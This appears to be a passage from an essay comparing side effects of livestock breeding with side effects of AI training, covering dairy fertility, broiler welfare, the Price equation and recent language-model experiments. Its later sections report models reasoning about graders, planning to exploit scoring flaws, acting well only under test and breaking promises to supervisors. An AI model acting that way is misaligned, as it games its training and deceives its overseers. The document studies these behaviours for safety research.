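The research project EconWelfare uses an idea that makes the distinction more exact. It describes a frontier made up of the best known combinations of animal welfare and productivity. Producers on the frontier can improve welfare only by giving up some productivity, while producers who fall short of it may be able to improve both. Suppose a breeder can choose among three indexes:

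| Index | Breeder's profit | Animals' welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 |
| B | 110 | 60 |
| C | 105 | 80 |

Using index A is a mistake, because B is better for both the breeder and the animals. Once the figures are known, self-interest is enough to make the breeder switch from A to B, but not from B to C, which would reduce profit by 5 units. A breeder can therefore correct the mistake and still do the animals serious harm.

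Three tests help to distinguish the readings: whether the harm reduced profit, whether breeders knew about it, and whether they corrected it when it became expensive or only under outside pressure. A disease that kills 2% more chickens costs money, but breeders may still earn more overall if the same selection cuts feed costs by 10%, so the profit test should compare their earnings with what a different selection index would have earned. Breeders' ignorance of a harm is also ambiguous evidence, since they have less reason to look for harms that cost them nothing.

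### Dairy infertility as a mistaken objective

Infertility costs dairy farmers money, because a cow has to calve to start giving milk again. The higher profits from Norwegian cows in the Northern Irish trial suggest that a different breeding goal could have left both farmers and cows better off.

Breeders also seem to have been mistaken about the facts, since early experiments gave conflicting results and Irish breeders expected better management to make up for the genetic decline. American evaluators later added fertility to an index meant to make farmers money, which looks like people correcting a mistake that had cost them money.

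Breeding companies sell semen, while farmers own the infertile cows, so a company could have passed the cost of infertility on to its customers for a time. American farmers had little basis for objecting until someone published breeding values for pregnancy rate. They could then buy a different bull's semen. Selection on an economic index also protects cows' fertility only up to the point where further improvement stops being profitable.

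### Hungry parent birds as a passed-on cost

Farmers deliberately ration the feed of broilers' parents, so they know the birds are hungry. The Animal Welfare Committee, which advises the British government, explains in its *Opinion on breeding and breeding technologies in commercial livestock agriculture* (2026) that the rations meet basic nutritional needs but don't satisfy the birds' appetite, which can cause hunger, frustration and abnormal repetitive behaviour. According to the committee, the industry often sees such harms as necessary, and they affect relatively few animals, though Pym's figures still imply about 400 million parent birds.

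Rationing is profitable because rationed hens produce far more chicks than hens that eat freely. It also keeps them healthier, so letting today's birds eat freely would relieve their hunger but harm their health. Both problems arise because breeders have created birds that want more food than they can safely eat.

Dawkins and Layton (2012), in *Breeding for better welfare*, blame slow progress on the seemingly conflicting demands of welfare, commercial production and food security. They want breeding programmes to give welfare a higher priority while still producing birds that farmers can raise at a profit. One of their goals is parent birds that need no feed restriction. Fourteen years later, the Animal Welfare Committee still described restriction as common. The clearest exceptions are outside the mainstream industry. British organic standards, for example, forbid restricting chickens'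 feed and require slow-growing types.

The hunger has been known and profitable, and breeders have so far left it largely uncorrected. They may eventually have a financial reason to act. In a 2018 lecture reported by Poultry World, the geneticist Michèle Tixier-Boichard said that companies can restrict the parents' diets only to a point. If further rationing reduced the number of chicks, breeding for a smaller appetite would pay for itself.

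### Fast growth as a mixed case

The people who launched the modern broiler wanted a meatier chicken, and they got one. In *Unbuilding the Chicken of Tomorrow*, McKenna writes that the supermarket chain A&P proposed a national contest for such a bird, which the US Department of Agriculture sponsored. The winning birds of 1948 reached 1.4 to 1.8 kilograms in just over twelve weeks. American broilers now average 3 kilograms in under seven weeks. McKenna writes that for most of the industry's biggest companies, failing hearts and weak legs were "an acceptable cost".

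That description fits some of the harms better than others. Ascites kills birds that farmers have already paid to feed, and breeders appear to have treated it as a mistake worth correcting, since they responded by selecting for stronger hearts and lungs. *Welfare in farm animals from an animal-centred point of view* (Huber, 2024) cites a British estimate of 1.8 to 2.4 million affected broilers a year, about 0.2% of the more than one billion raised. An older worldwide estimate was 4.7%, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.

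Pain may not reduce profits much, because a chicken in pain can still reach a good weight. According to McKenna, the animal scientist John Webster observed in the 1990s that about a quarter of birds in the heavy strains were in chronic pain for about a third of their lives, which is two weeks for a bird slaughtered at six weeks. Breeders began selecting for sound legs around 1990, but they have little financial reason to continue once nearly all the birds survive and grow well. The same problem occurs in laying hens. Huber reports that broken breastbones and fatty livers do not always reduce the number of eggs a hen lays, so a farmer's egg records can be excellent even when the hens are badly injured.

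Breeding companies argue that their interests largely coincide with the birds'. Aviagen's *Decades of Breeding for Welfare and Sustainability* (2023) describes long-term targets for economic efficiency as "closely aligned" with welfare and sustainability. Cobb's genetics director, Frank Siewerdt, makes a similar case in Farmers Weekly's *How geneticists are breeding for better broilers welfare* and adds that feedback from company vets does not support claims that modern broilers have trouble walking. The argument works well for ascites, less well for lameness, and not at all for the parent birds, whose hunger makes chick production more efficient.

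### The defence that breeders follow demand

Breeders also say that they supply what their customers order. Tixier-Boichard argued that the companies were only responding to demand from poultry producers, who were unaware of the problems. The Animal Welfare Committee describes similar pressure from supermarkets, which want uniform products at low prices, and from abattoirs, which want animals of a standard size. Producers who want slower-growing birds can already buy them from breeders.

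This is a fair point about any one company, which could lose its customers to a rival if it alone stopped selling fast-growing birds. But customers' demand depends on what they know and what sellers have told them. The committee traces British shoppers' preference for brown eggs partly to 1970s marketing that encouraged the belief that they were healthier. Brown hens still lay about 90% of the eggs sold in the UK, even though some white hens may peck each other less and can lay for 100 weeks instead of 78. Shoppers probably know even less about the breeds of chicken they eat. Andrew deCoriolis, who runs the campaign group Farm Forward, told McKenna that polling shows they know "effectively nothing about genetics".

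McInerney (2002), in *Animal welfare: ethics, economics and productivity*, gives an economist's account of how this situation arises. When people first domesticate an animal, food, shelter and treatment raise both its welfare and its output. Beyond some point, people can increase output only by reducing welfare, and eventually the animal is under so much stress that it cannot survive. If nobody values welfare, it is rational to operate as close to this limit as is prudent. McInerney noted that many people already saw ascites in broilers and infertility in dairy cows as signs that farming was very close to it.

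The model helps explain why breeders correct some harms and leave others. Near the point of collapse, harm to the animals reduces output, so breeders have their own reasons to stop. Well before that point, animals can suffer a good deal without making anyone else worse off. But McInerney's curve is a conceptual framework and was not estimated from data, so it can't be used to place a particular breed.

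In McInerney's economics, an animal's welfare has value only to the extent that people care about it. But McInerney does not think society should leave the matter to shoppers, because rich people have more influence in a market than poor people. Vegetarians also have no influence there over how farmers keep chickens, although they are as entitled to an opinion as anyone else. Other writers start from the animal's own welfare, and on that view harm passed on to the animal is wrong even if no customer minds. Huber argues that most farm animals are already beyond their physiological limits, and Mark and Sandøe's warning about genomic selection concerned harm to cows whether or not that harm cost farmers money.

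The Co-op, a British supermarket owned by its members, held a vote on chicken welfare. Jones (2023), of the campaign group Compassion in World Farming, reports that 96% of the 32,000 members who voted wanted the shop to adopt higher standards, including slower-growing breeds. The directors declined because of the cost. A person can consistently support a rule that raises everyone's prices and still buy the cheap chicken until the rule exists. This is a reply to the objection McInerney would make, that voting costs nothing and people who will not pay for something do not value it very much.

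### Pledges, a court ruling and national phase-outs

The standards in that vote were those of the Better Chicken Commitment, a voluntary pledge by food companies. The pledge has changed the breed of few birds in Britain. UKHospitality's *Hospitality industry launches sustainable chicken forum to drive welfare and sustainability progress* reports that slower-growing breeds make up only 5% of British production. At KFC in the UK and Ireland, the share was 0.7% in 2023, according to Footprint's *Welfare strategy targets better chicken production*.

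On 19 February 2026, eight restaurant businesses with 18 brands, including KFC, Nando's and Burger King, left the pledge. KFC had already dropped its promise on breeds in 2024 (eFeedLink, 2026). The businesses objected specifically to the breed requirement. UKHospitality, their trade body, cites a report for the poultry industry that found slower-growing birds produce 24.4% more greenhouse gas and need 34.5% more water. The report also estimated that a full switch could reduce European production by up to 44%, presumably if farmers built no new sheds.

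Other estimates are less severe. The newsletter article *“Better Chicken” Is Not Justice For Chickens* (Herbivore Club, 2026) summarizes a study by Wageningen researchers of the pledge's effects in six European countries. The researchers put the increase in carbon footprint at 6% on the farm and 11% after processing, and the increase in production costs at about 19% at both stages. McInerney had expected the percentage increase in cost from better welfare to shrink between farm and shop, because farm costs are at most half the price of milk or eggs and a smaller part of the price of most other foods. In this case it had not shrunk by the end of processing, perhaps because slower-growing birds have less breast meat, though transport and retail costs should still reduce the percentage.

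The environmental objection is real, but it can also become another way of ignoring the animals' welfare. AgNavigator's *Redefining ‘sustainable’* (2026) reports the Animal Welfare Committee's concern that many definitions of sustainability do not explicitly include animal welfare. A company that adopts such a definition as its goal will count the extra feed a slower-growing chicken eats but not the pain it avoids.

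The British government prefers persuasion to legislation. Defra's *Animal welfare strategy for England published* (2025) includes plans to promote slower-growing breeds, and Footprint found no sign that legislation was imminent. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Poultry* (2026), the minister Angela Eagle said that supermarkets that had made the pledge had kept it, and called the restaurants' withdrawal disappointing. In *Animal welfare strategy*, the National Farmers' Union (NFU) criticizes the "persistent push towards slower-growing breeds" and stresses that shoppers want affordable protein.

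English law already contains a strict rule. Farmers may keep animals only if they can reasonably expect, given the animals' genes or physical characteristics, to do so without any detrimental effect on their health or welfare. In the Court of Appeal's *Humane League UK v Secretary of State* (2024), three judges considered what this means for fast-growing chickens. They held that:

- the comparison is with animals of the same species that people have not bred in the same way
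- the harm must be one that better conditions cannot prevent
- minor or brief harm does not count
- higher productivity cannot be weighed against the harm

The last point matters most here, because it rules out accepting harm to the animals in exchange for gains to others. But the judges dismissed the appeal. The scientific evidence was in dispute, and they did not decide whether keeping fast-growing chickens is lawful. The government emphasized in a written answer in July that the court had found neither its policies nor its enforcement unlawful (UK Parliament, *Animal Welfare*, 2026). After the ruling, the charity that brought the case said it was considering action against large producers, according to the BBC's *Frankenchickens*. Parent birds might be a clearer case than broilers, since full feeding damages their health and rationing leaves them hungry, but the judgment did not settle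 that either.

Norway has gone further without a new law. Ryan (2026), in *Norway’s poultry industry to phase out standard broiler breeds*, reports that the industry has agreed to stop using fast-growing broilers by the end of 2027. The agreement followed six years of campaigning by Anima International, whose *Historic victory for animals* estimates that such breeds make up 60% of the 70 million chickens killed in the country each year. One producer, Norsk Kylling, had switched from the Ross 308 to the slower-growing Hubbard JA787 in 2017 and 2018, and told the government that it saw large improvements immediately. In the Netherlands, broilers that grow by less than 50 grams a day gained more than half the market, which Tixier-Boichard credited to a charity's campaign.

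These changes can be quick because the replacement birds already exist, and producers can order them without waiting for breeders to create a new chicken. The switch was delayed mainly by a lack of pressure to pay for it, as one would expect of a cost passed on to the animals.

### Why the distinction matters for AI

Dairy infertility fits the argument about proxies. Breeders wanted profitable cows but selected mostly for milk, and the cows lost fertility that the breeders would have paid to keep. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by leaving something it values out of a training objective, and better measurement would help it avoid or correct the mistake.

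The hungry parent birds fit that argument only if their welfare was part of the goal. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the loss falls on the person whose values the machine is supposed to serve. If that person is the breeder, the birds' hunger doesn't count as a loss. It may be a serious loss if the person stands for society as a whole, but the breeder was never trying to serve society. The hunger also isn't evidence that people notice side effects late, because farmers impose it deliberately every day.

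The equivalent in AI would be a company that gets the system it wants while its users or the public bear the harm. Better forecasts alone would not prevent this, because the company could foresee the harm and still profit from going ahead. Customers, courts or regulators would have to change what the company gains or loses, as with chickens.

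## How selecting genomes differs from training by gradient descent

Leaving honesty out of an AI's training objective is the same kind of mistake as leaving fertility out of a dairy breeding index. Whether it causes similar damage depends on how selection and gradient descent change traits that nobody measures. The two processes share much of their mathematics, but differences between a herd and a network make some harms easier to correct in AI and others harder to notice.

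### The multi-trait selection equation

The formula for a correlated response handles one selected trait and one unselected trait. Geneticists extend it to any number of traits with

Δz = G × β

Δz lists the change in each trait's average over one generation. The selection gradient, β, lists how strongly selection favours each trait when the others stay the same. G is the genetic covariance matrix, a table with each trait's inherited variance on the diagonal and the covariances between traits everywhere else.

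In the earlier dairy example, breeders chose the best fifth of their animals on milk alone, so the gradient is 1.4 for milk and 0 for fertility. With both traits in phenotypic standard deviations, G is

| | Milk | Fertility |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | 0.35 | −0.035 |
| Fertility | −0.035 | 0.04 |

The change in each trait is its row multiplied by the gradients and added up:

Milk: 0.35 × 1.4 + (−0.035) × 0 = 0.49

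Fertility: (−0.035) × 1.4 + 0.04 × 0 ≈ −0.05

Fertility has a selection gradient of zero, but it still falls under selection for milk because the two traits have a genetic covariance of −0.035. If every entry in a trait's row of the genetic covariance matrix were zero, the trait would not respond to selection, however strong.

### The Price equation

George Price published a more general equation in 1970:

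Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is an animal's value for a trait, and w is its number of offspring divided by the average number. The covariance is how far the parents' average z, weighted by w, exceeds the herd's average. The other term is the average difference between offspring and their parents, also weighted by w. In the herd that averaged 80 litres of milk, the chosen parents averaged 120 and their daughters 92. The covariance is therefore 40, the second term is −28, and the herd's average rises by 12 litres.

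In reinforcement learning, the equation applies to a model's outputs instead of to animals. If half of all answers are flattering and a training step makes flattering answers 1.2 times as likely, their share rises to 60%. The equation's second term disappears because the step doesn't change how flattering a given answer is. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) applied the equation to this kind of training in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* and found that a trait cannot rise or fall if no output shows it.

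### One law for selection and gradient methods

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from the Price equation and derives a law that covers both breeding and AI training:

Δθ = M × f + b + ξ

θ stands for the traits of a population or the weights of a network. The force, f, is the direction in which performance improves, and the matrix M rescales it. The bias, b, covers influences such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise.

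To get there, Frank fits a straight line to the relationship between fitness and a trait. The covariance in the Price equation then equals the slope of the line times the trait's variance. With several traits, it becomes a covariance matrix times a list of slopes, which has the same form as the multi-trait selection equation. Frank then lets the population bunch together until it is effectively a single point. The slopes become the gradient that a training algorithm calculates, and some other matrix has to replace the covariance matrix. The main methods differ largely in that matrix:

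| Method | What M contains |
|---|---|
| Selection | Covariances between traits in the population |
| Newton's method | The inverse of the curvature at the current point |
| Plain gradient descent | The same step size for every weight |
| Adam, a common way of training networks | A separate step size for each weight, based on past gradients |

Frank presents the law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. Almost any update fits it, since whatever M × f leaves out can go into b or ξ. The law therefore cannot show that side effects in networks will be as large as those in livestock, but it does help locate a difference in where M comes from. A herd's M consists of covariances that result from its history, and breeders have to estimate them from records, while developers set M when they choose a training algorithm.

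Plain gradient descent can have side effects that resemble those of breeding, even though it does not link one weight to another, because different behaviours depend on the same weights. Suppose a tiny network with weights u and v outputs u + v for question A and u − 2v for question B, and the developer wants a higher output for A. The gradient for A is 1 for each weight, so one update with a step size of 0.1 adds 0.1 to both. The output for A rises by 0.2, and the output for B falls by 0.1.

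The answers conflict because they depend on the weights in partly opposite ways. Multiplying each weight's two coefficients and adding the products gives 1 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = −1, which corresponds to the genetic covariance between milk and fertility.

If nobody measures B, it falls as fertility did. A developer who also measures B can avoid this by adding 0.126 to u and 0.063 to v, a step of the same length that leaves B unchanged and raises A by 0.19. Protecting B this way reduces the progress on A by about 5%. In the dairy example, protecting fertility reduced progress by equally little only if breeders knew every breeding value exactly. A network developer has close to that exact knowledge for any output they have measured, because a computer can calculate exactly how each weight affects it.

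### Where a developer has the advantage

A breeder can choose only among the animals that chance has produced, and each chosen animal passes on a random half of its genes, good and bad together. That is how Chief's useful genes and lethal mutation both spread through the Holstein breed. Gradient descent calculates a correction for every weight, so it doesn't have to wait for chance to produce a useful variant. This freedom is a great help when the objective is right, but when the objective is wrong, it brings the network closer to the machine in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, which can reach any combination of attributes that capacity permits.

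Reinforcement learning resembles breeding more than other gradient-based training does. A model has to produce a good output before training can make that output more likely, and developers often score the output as a whole. Training may therefore reinforce flaws in a successful answer along with whatever made it succeed.

Saved versions of a model are a better safeguard than any gene bank. A developer who reloads last month's weights gets back exactly last month's model, while an old bull's genes return diluted by those of modern cows. A saved version is also an excellent control line because the file does not change, whereas researchers have had to keep breeding new generations of the 1957 chickens to keep the line alive. Saved versions therefore considerably weaken the claim that losses are hard to undo.

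Reloading an earlier version of a model discards every improvement made since, so a company may prefer to patch the newer version and risk the patch failing. Reloading also doesn't affect copies of the weights that other people have downloaded, and it can't remove a fault present in every saved version. It only works if somebody notices the fault while people still control the system.

A training run can take much less time than a generation of animals, so a developer can repeat a small run from several random starting points and see which side effects recur. Most long-term selection lines exist only once, which makes it hard to tell which of their side effects are due to chance. But speed is a disadvantage when a harm takes a long time to appear. If a company releases a new model every month and users need six months to notice that a model has made them worse at their work, six more versions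 will be out by then. Genomic selection created the same problem in dairy cattle over a longer timescale.

Language models have also learned many human concepts from text. A selection index contains a dozen or perhaps forty traits, and nothing in a cow's genome represents what people want from a cow. A developer can train a model towards a written description of honest behaviour, and the model may then avoid a form of deception that nobody thought to list. This could be a large advantage, since many breeding harms involved traits missing from the index. But a model can explain honesty without being honest, so training has to connect the concept to what the model does. If one concept influences many behaviours, training that distorts it could also cause faults in all of them.

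### What a breeder need not worry about

Selection eventually damages animals in ways that breeders cannot ignore, because infertile animals leave no offspring. Damage to a network does not limit training in the same way. A model that has become less honest runs as well as before, and its training continues at the same pace unless dishonesty lowers its score.

The limits of an animal's body also cause some of the side effects, if growth and reproduction compete for the same energy. Networks have limited capacity too, but large ones may have more room for unrelated behaviours to change separately. In a network with a million weights, two random directions of change would typically have a correlation of about 0.001 in magnitude. Behaviours that draw on the same concepts presumably overlap much more. A large network may therefore have fewer harmful conflicts than an animal, but they won't necessarily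 become visible.

Models can reason about how people will score them, whereas chickens don't know that the heaviest birds get to breed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) cites evidence that such reasoning became more common during a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3. It also cites cases in which models trained on coding tasks wrote in their reasoning that they intended to exploit flaws in the scoring.

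This difference limits how reassuring successful corrections in breeding can be. An X-ray of a broiler's leg shows the same bone whether or not the bird is a candidate for breeding, so once breeders decide to measure a trait, they can mostly trust the result. A model that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal this. The breeding record contains no example of such behavior, so we cannot use it to estimate how likely the behavior is. Reasoning about the grader is not necessarily harmful, though, since a model might work out what a good grader would want and do that everywhere.

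### The dispute over analogies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training an AI for a goal will not reliably make it pursue that goal. They compare training to natural selection, which favoured reproduction but produced people who use contraception. Paul Christiano considers this analogy fairly weak because developers can deliberately shape training, and he prefers a comparison with animal breeding. He expects that people bred to be friendly and to accept correction would probably turn out that way, at least across the present range of human behaviour. He thinks that if the smartest of the friendly people kept running the programme carefully, it might not break down until people's abilities were far beyond those of present humans.

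Others who favour the breeding analogy point to dogs. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and most breeds seldom attack people unprompted. This is weaker evidence than the livestock experiments, since nobody kept records while wolves were becoming dogs. It is still relevant because people selected dogs partly for behaviour they wanted to live with, whereas broiler breeders selected for weight and for decades paid little attention to leg health. The contrast suggests the outcome depends heavily on how close the proxy is to what people want. Even so, breeders of pugs and bulldogs achieved the look they wanted but also produced dogs that struggle to breathe.

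Critics reply that breeders start from a known animal. Dogs vary in fairly predictable ways, and small steps can take a breeder only so far from a dog, while nobody understands most of what happens inside a large network. This objection is strongest for networks that start from random weights. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that people have already studied, and developers often penalize the model for moving too far from its starting point. People had also kept chickens for thousands of years and still failed to foresee that birds would develop ascites near sea level, so familiarity helped breeders less than the objection implies. If critics are right that networks are much less constrained, surprises should be more common in AI than in livestock.

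The critics also argue that traits nobody monitors will drift. A tiger can be bright orange to human eyes because its prey cannot easily tell orange from green, so the colour does not give it away. Developers may similarly be blind to some feature of their models. Livestock offer better evidence than tigers, but for the narrower claim that unmonitored traits changed when they were correlated with selected ones. Some of these traits changed for the better. Under the 1971 American dairy index, for example, calving became easier although breeders gave it no weight.

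People also disagree about how much it matters that countless different networks could pass the same test. Their number would be alarming if training picked one at random, but gradient descent tends to find simple solutions. The dispute is therefore about whether the simplest solution that fits the training data is the one the developers intended. It might not be, since pleasing the grader might be simpler than being honest. Breeding provides little evidence either way, because selection among existing gene variants has no obvious equivalent of gradient descent's tendency toward simple solutions.

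Another objection is that the breeding analogy leaves out a drastic change of surroundings. Human appetites suited the conditions in which they evolved and became a problem when technology offered new ways to satisfy them. Similarly, an AI that behaves well as an assistant might behave differently if it could seize power. Livestock have also changed surroundings, sometimes with bad results, as when Irish farmers put cows of North American ancestry on grass or when hens selected in single cages had to live in groups. But breeders could have tried a few animals in the new conditions first. A developer cannot safely give an AI real power as a trial, and a capable model might not believe that a simulated trial was real.

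Even some people who prefer the breeding analogy think that experiments on trained networks should replace it, because networks behave in ways that have no close precedent in animals. They are surely right when it comes to estimating the size and frequency of side effects. Breeding can still suggest what to test, such as whether a behaviour looks stable only because a filter or a human reviewer is compensating for its decline.

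### Why traits spread in reinforcement learning

Developers can interpret such experiments better if they have a theory that predicts which traits training will spread. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research proposed one in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It is meant to help find and remove the pressure behind an unwanted trait, instead of suppressing the trait afterwards. The researchers tested it on several training set-ups and models.

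Such a theory might explain traits such as reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model habitually reasons about what will earn a high score and acts on that reasoning, whatever the task.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay with a simple mathematical model, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that reason about reward and those that rely on a task-specific skill. The more successful kind becomes more common, much as a fitter type does in a population. Both kinds improve with practice and can reach the same top score. On a single task, reward-seeking can win if it starts out more successful or improves fast enough to catch up. With many tasks, it can gain a further advantage because the habit of reasoning about reward may carry over between tasks.

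Suppose one attempt in a thousand is reward-seeking at first, and each training step multiplies the odds of reward-seeking by 1.01 until the model masters the task-specific skill, which takes 100 steps per task. After that, reward-seeking has no advantage.

| 1,000 training steps spent on | Steps with an advantage | Growth in the odds | Final share of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 100 | 2.7 times | 0.3% |
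| Ten tasks | 1,000 | About 21,000 times | 95% |

The example assumes that the habit carries over completely between tasks and the specific skills not at all, so real differences should be smaller. *Physics of RL* acknowledges that its assumptions are also unrealistic. For instance, it sorts every attempt into one of two kinds, and it assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way does nothing for attempts that reason about reward. It recommends testing its model on small language models in which researchers can measure or set each quantity. In its simulations, reward-seeking increased with the variety of tasks, but they assumed that reward-seeking gives better results on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do.

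If the prediction holds for large models, testing under varied conditions, which works well in breeding, would have a drawback in AI. Aviagen tests birds on farms as well as in very clean houses, and a bird needs sound feet to do well in both. A model trained on many kinds of task could score well by becoming good at each of them or by learning to work out what each grader rewards, and the developer could not tell which had happened from the scores alone.

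## Side effects measured in AI training

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested whether traits that nobody rewards change in language models as they do in livestock.

### Sycophancy that nobody rewarded

Soubki and colleagues trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights), tiny by current standards, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question included a user's guess, and the model earned a reward for a correct answer whether or not that answer matched the guess. The researchers varied how often the guesses were right and trained three copies of the model in each condition, each for 100 updates.

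The sycophancy test used 512 other questions, each asked twice with a different wrong hint. The score is 0 for a model that ignores hints, since it picks a given wrong answer equally often in both versions, and 1 for a model that always copies the hint.

| Hints correct in training | Copies that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
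| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so copying the hint beats guessing only if hints are right more often than that. Sycophancy appeared only when hints were right more than 25% of the time, as a breeder would expect of a trait correlated with the selected one. Chance also mattered, since copies of the model trained in the same condition behaved differently. The two Dummerstorf mouse lines bred for large litters diverged similarly.

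Copying earned less reward than doing the arithmetic could have. In the 50% condition, a model that always copies gets half its training questions right, while the models trained without hints reached 99%. Copying was probably easier to learn early on, and a model that copies gets little practice at arithmetic.

Copying a correct hint earns reward, so this is not a pure side effect. It resembles the behaviour of the hens selected in single cages, which did harm once their surroundings changed. A simulation in the same paper is a cleaner test. Each possible action had a hidden quality that determined its reward and a label that had no effect on reward. Training made the label more common when it tended to accompany high quality and rarer when it tended to accompany low quality.

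The covariance term of the Price equation matched the measured change in sycophancy to within 0.016, averaged over the three copies in each condition. For a trait like this one, the equation is true by definition, so the match shows only that the researchers could estimate the covariance accurately from samples. They also needed the model from after each update to calculate the covariance, so they were explaining a change that had already happened. Breeders, by contrast, use the formula for a correlated response to forecast the next generation.

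### Features inside the model

A second experiment came closer to a forecast. Soubki and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems and used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to split its internal activity into 32,768 features. Before training, they picked five features most active when the model answered correctly, five most active when it answered wrongly, and five with almost no relationship to correctness.

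Over 20 updates, the first group generally became more active and the second less active, while the third stayed close to its starting level overall. Most of the change happened in the first five updates, but the model's answers kept improving after that. The covariance term correlated at 0.98 with the changes from one update to the next.

The researchers had simplified the problem by training only the layers above the one they measured, so training could change which answers the model gave but not how active a feature was for a given answer. When they trained every layer, activity for a given answer changed too. For features that had initially correlated with correct answers, this change averaged 55% of the size of the total change. Selection among answers raised one such feature's activity in the first three updates, but changes in the model's internal workings lowered it by more, so a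 forecast based on the initial correlation would have got the direction wrong.

The experiment cannot show what share of a model's traits drift during training, because the researchers deliberately chose the features most closely related to success. The models were also small and the training runs short, so the results are weak evidence about the size of side effects in a commercial system. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for an unwanted trait from the reward, which is equivalent to adding fertility to a dairy index. They have not tested this, and it would work only for traits that developers already measure.

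### When the true score starts to fall

Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the main model to raise its scores. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of optimizing strongly for such a proxy. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people as the "gold" standard and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimized for a small model's score, the gold score rose at first and then fell.

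One of their methods was to generate n answers and keep the one the proxy rated highest. The gain in the gold score then followed

R = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the quality of the proxy. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Picking the best of 6 answers gives a gain of about 0.75, and picking the best of 150 gives about 1, the maximum. Picking the best of 22,000 brings the gain back down to 0.75, although the proxy's score is higher than ever. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they extended the test to 60,000.

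Normally distributed noise in the proxy could only have slowed the gold score's rise, so either the noise had a different distribution or another of the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law was involved.

Better proxies delay the problem, but improving them takes much more data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of answers. The highest true score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the relationship were exactly proportional, the 500-fold increase in data would raise that score by only about 40%. They compare the process to picking the best of many random draws, which is also how breeders choose parents. Their experiments only selected or reweighted existing answers, so the rule still needs testing on models that keep learning.

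*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. Breeders who correct one known side effect can likewise be left with others.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% between training steps 15 and 45 of 476, while its proxy score rose. By the end, its accuracy on a larger test was 43 percentage points lower than before training, though its answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

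Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always lead to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. Harm depends on whether the errors favour the answers that optimization pushes toward. Similarly, in genetics, the effect on an omitted trait depends on its correlation with the selected one. But breeders have no gold score for an animal's overall worth, so a similar turning point would be much harder to find in a herd.

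### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one narrow fault can affect behaviour that seems unrelated. Betley and colleagues (2025) documented this effect, known as emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write insecure code starts to misbehave on other tasks. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result at OpenAI, where a model was trained to give bad medical advice. Its score on a health test fell by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its score on general alignment questions fell by 0.46.

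In the dairy example, selection changed fertility only a tenth as fast as milk. In the AI case, the effect outside the trained subject was at least as large as the effect within it, though the health score had less room to fall. One explanation is that the model has learned to imitate many kinds of character, and training on bad advice in one subject brings out a character that is harmful in general. The nearest equivalent in animals is a gene that affects several traits, but few genes change so many traits at once.

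The main experiment tested whether rewarding some good behaviours improves others too. Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They then used 53 other tests of alignment and benefit to users to compare this model with one trained using the same computing power. It did better on 44 tests and significantly worse on three, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher.

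In a stricter experiment, the added conversations were all about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, including one that checks whether it cheats on impossible coding tasks. The rewards caused the improvement, since the mixed-subject conversations had no significant effect when the researchers rewarded general helpfulness instead.

As a side effect of training for good behaviour, the model refused 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. But it did at least as well as the comparison model on tests of science, mathematics, coding and following instructions. Dairy breeders, by contrast, had to give up some progress in milk production to protect fertility.

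These results come from OpenAI's tests of its own models. A model might also behave better because it detects that it is being tested. The average gain was 3.6 points on the 16 tests that used data from real users, compared with 9.1 points overall. The benefit probably extends to ordinary use, but the overall average may overstate it.

### Learning what the grader wants

High scores alone don't show whether a model is trying to do what its developers want or to satisfy its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

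They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by using a certain tool, and it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The models came from an early and a late stage of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
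|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
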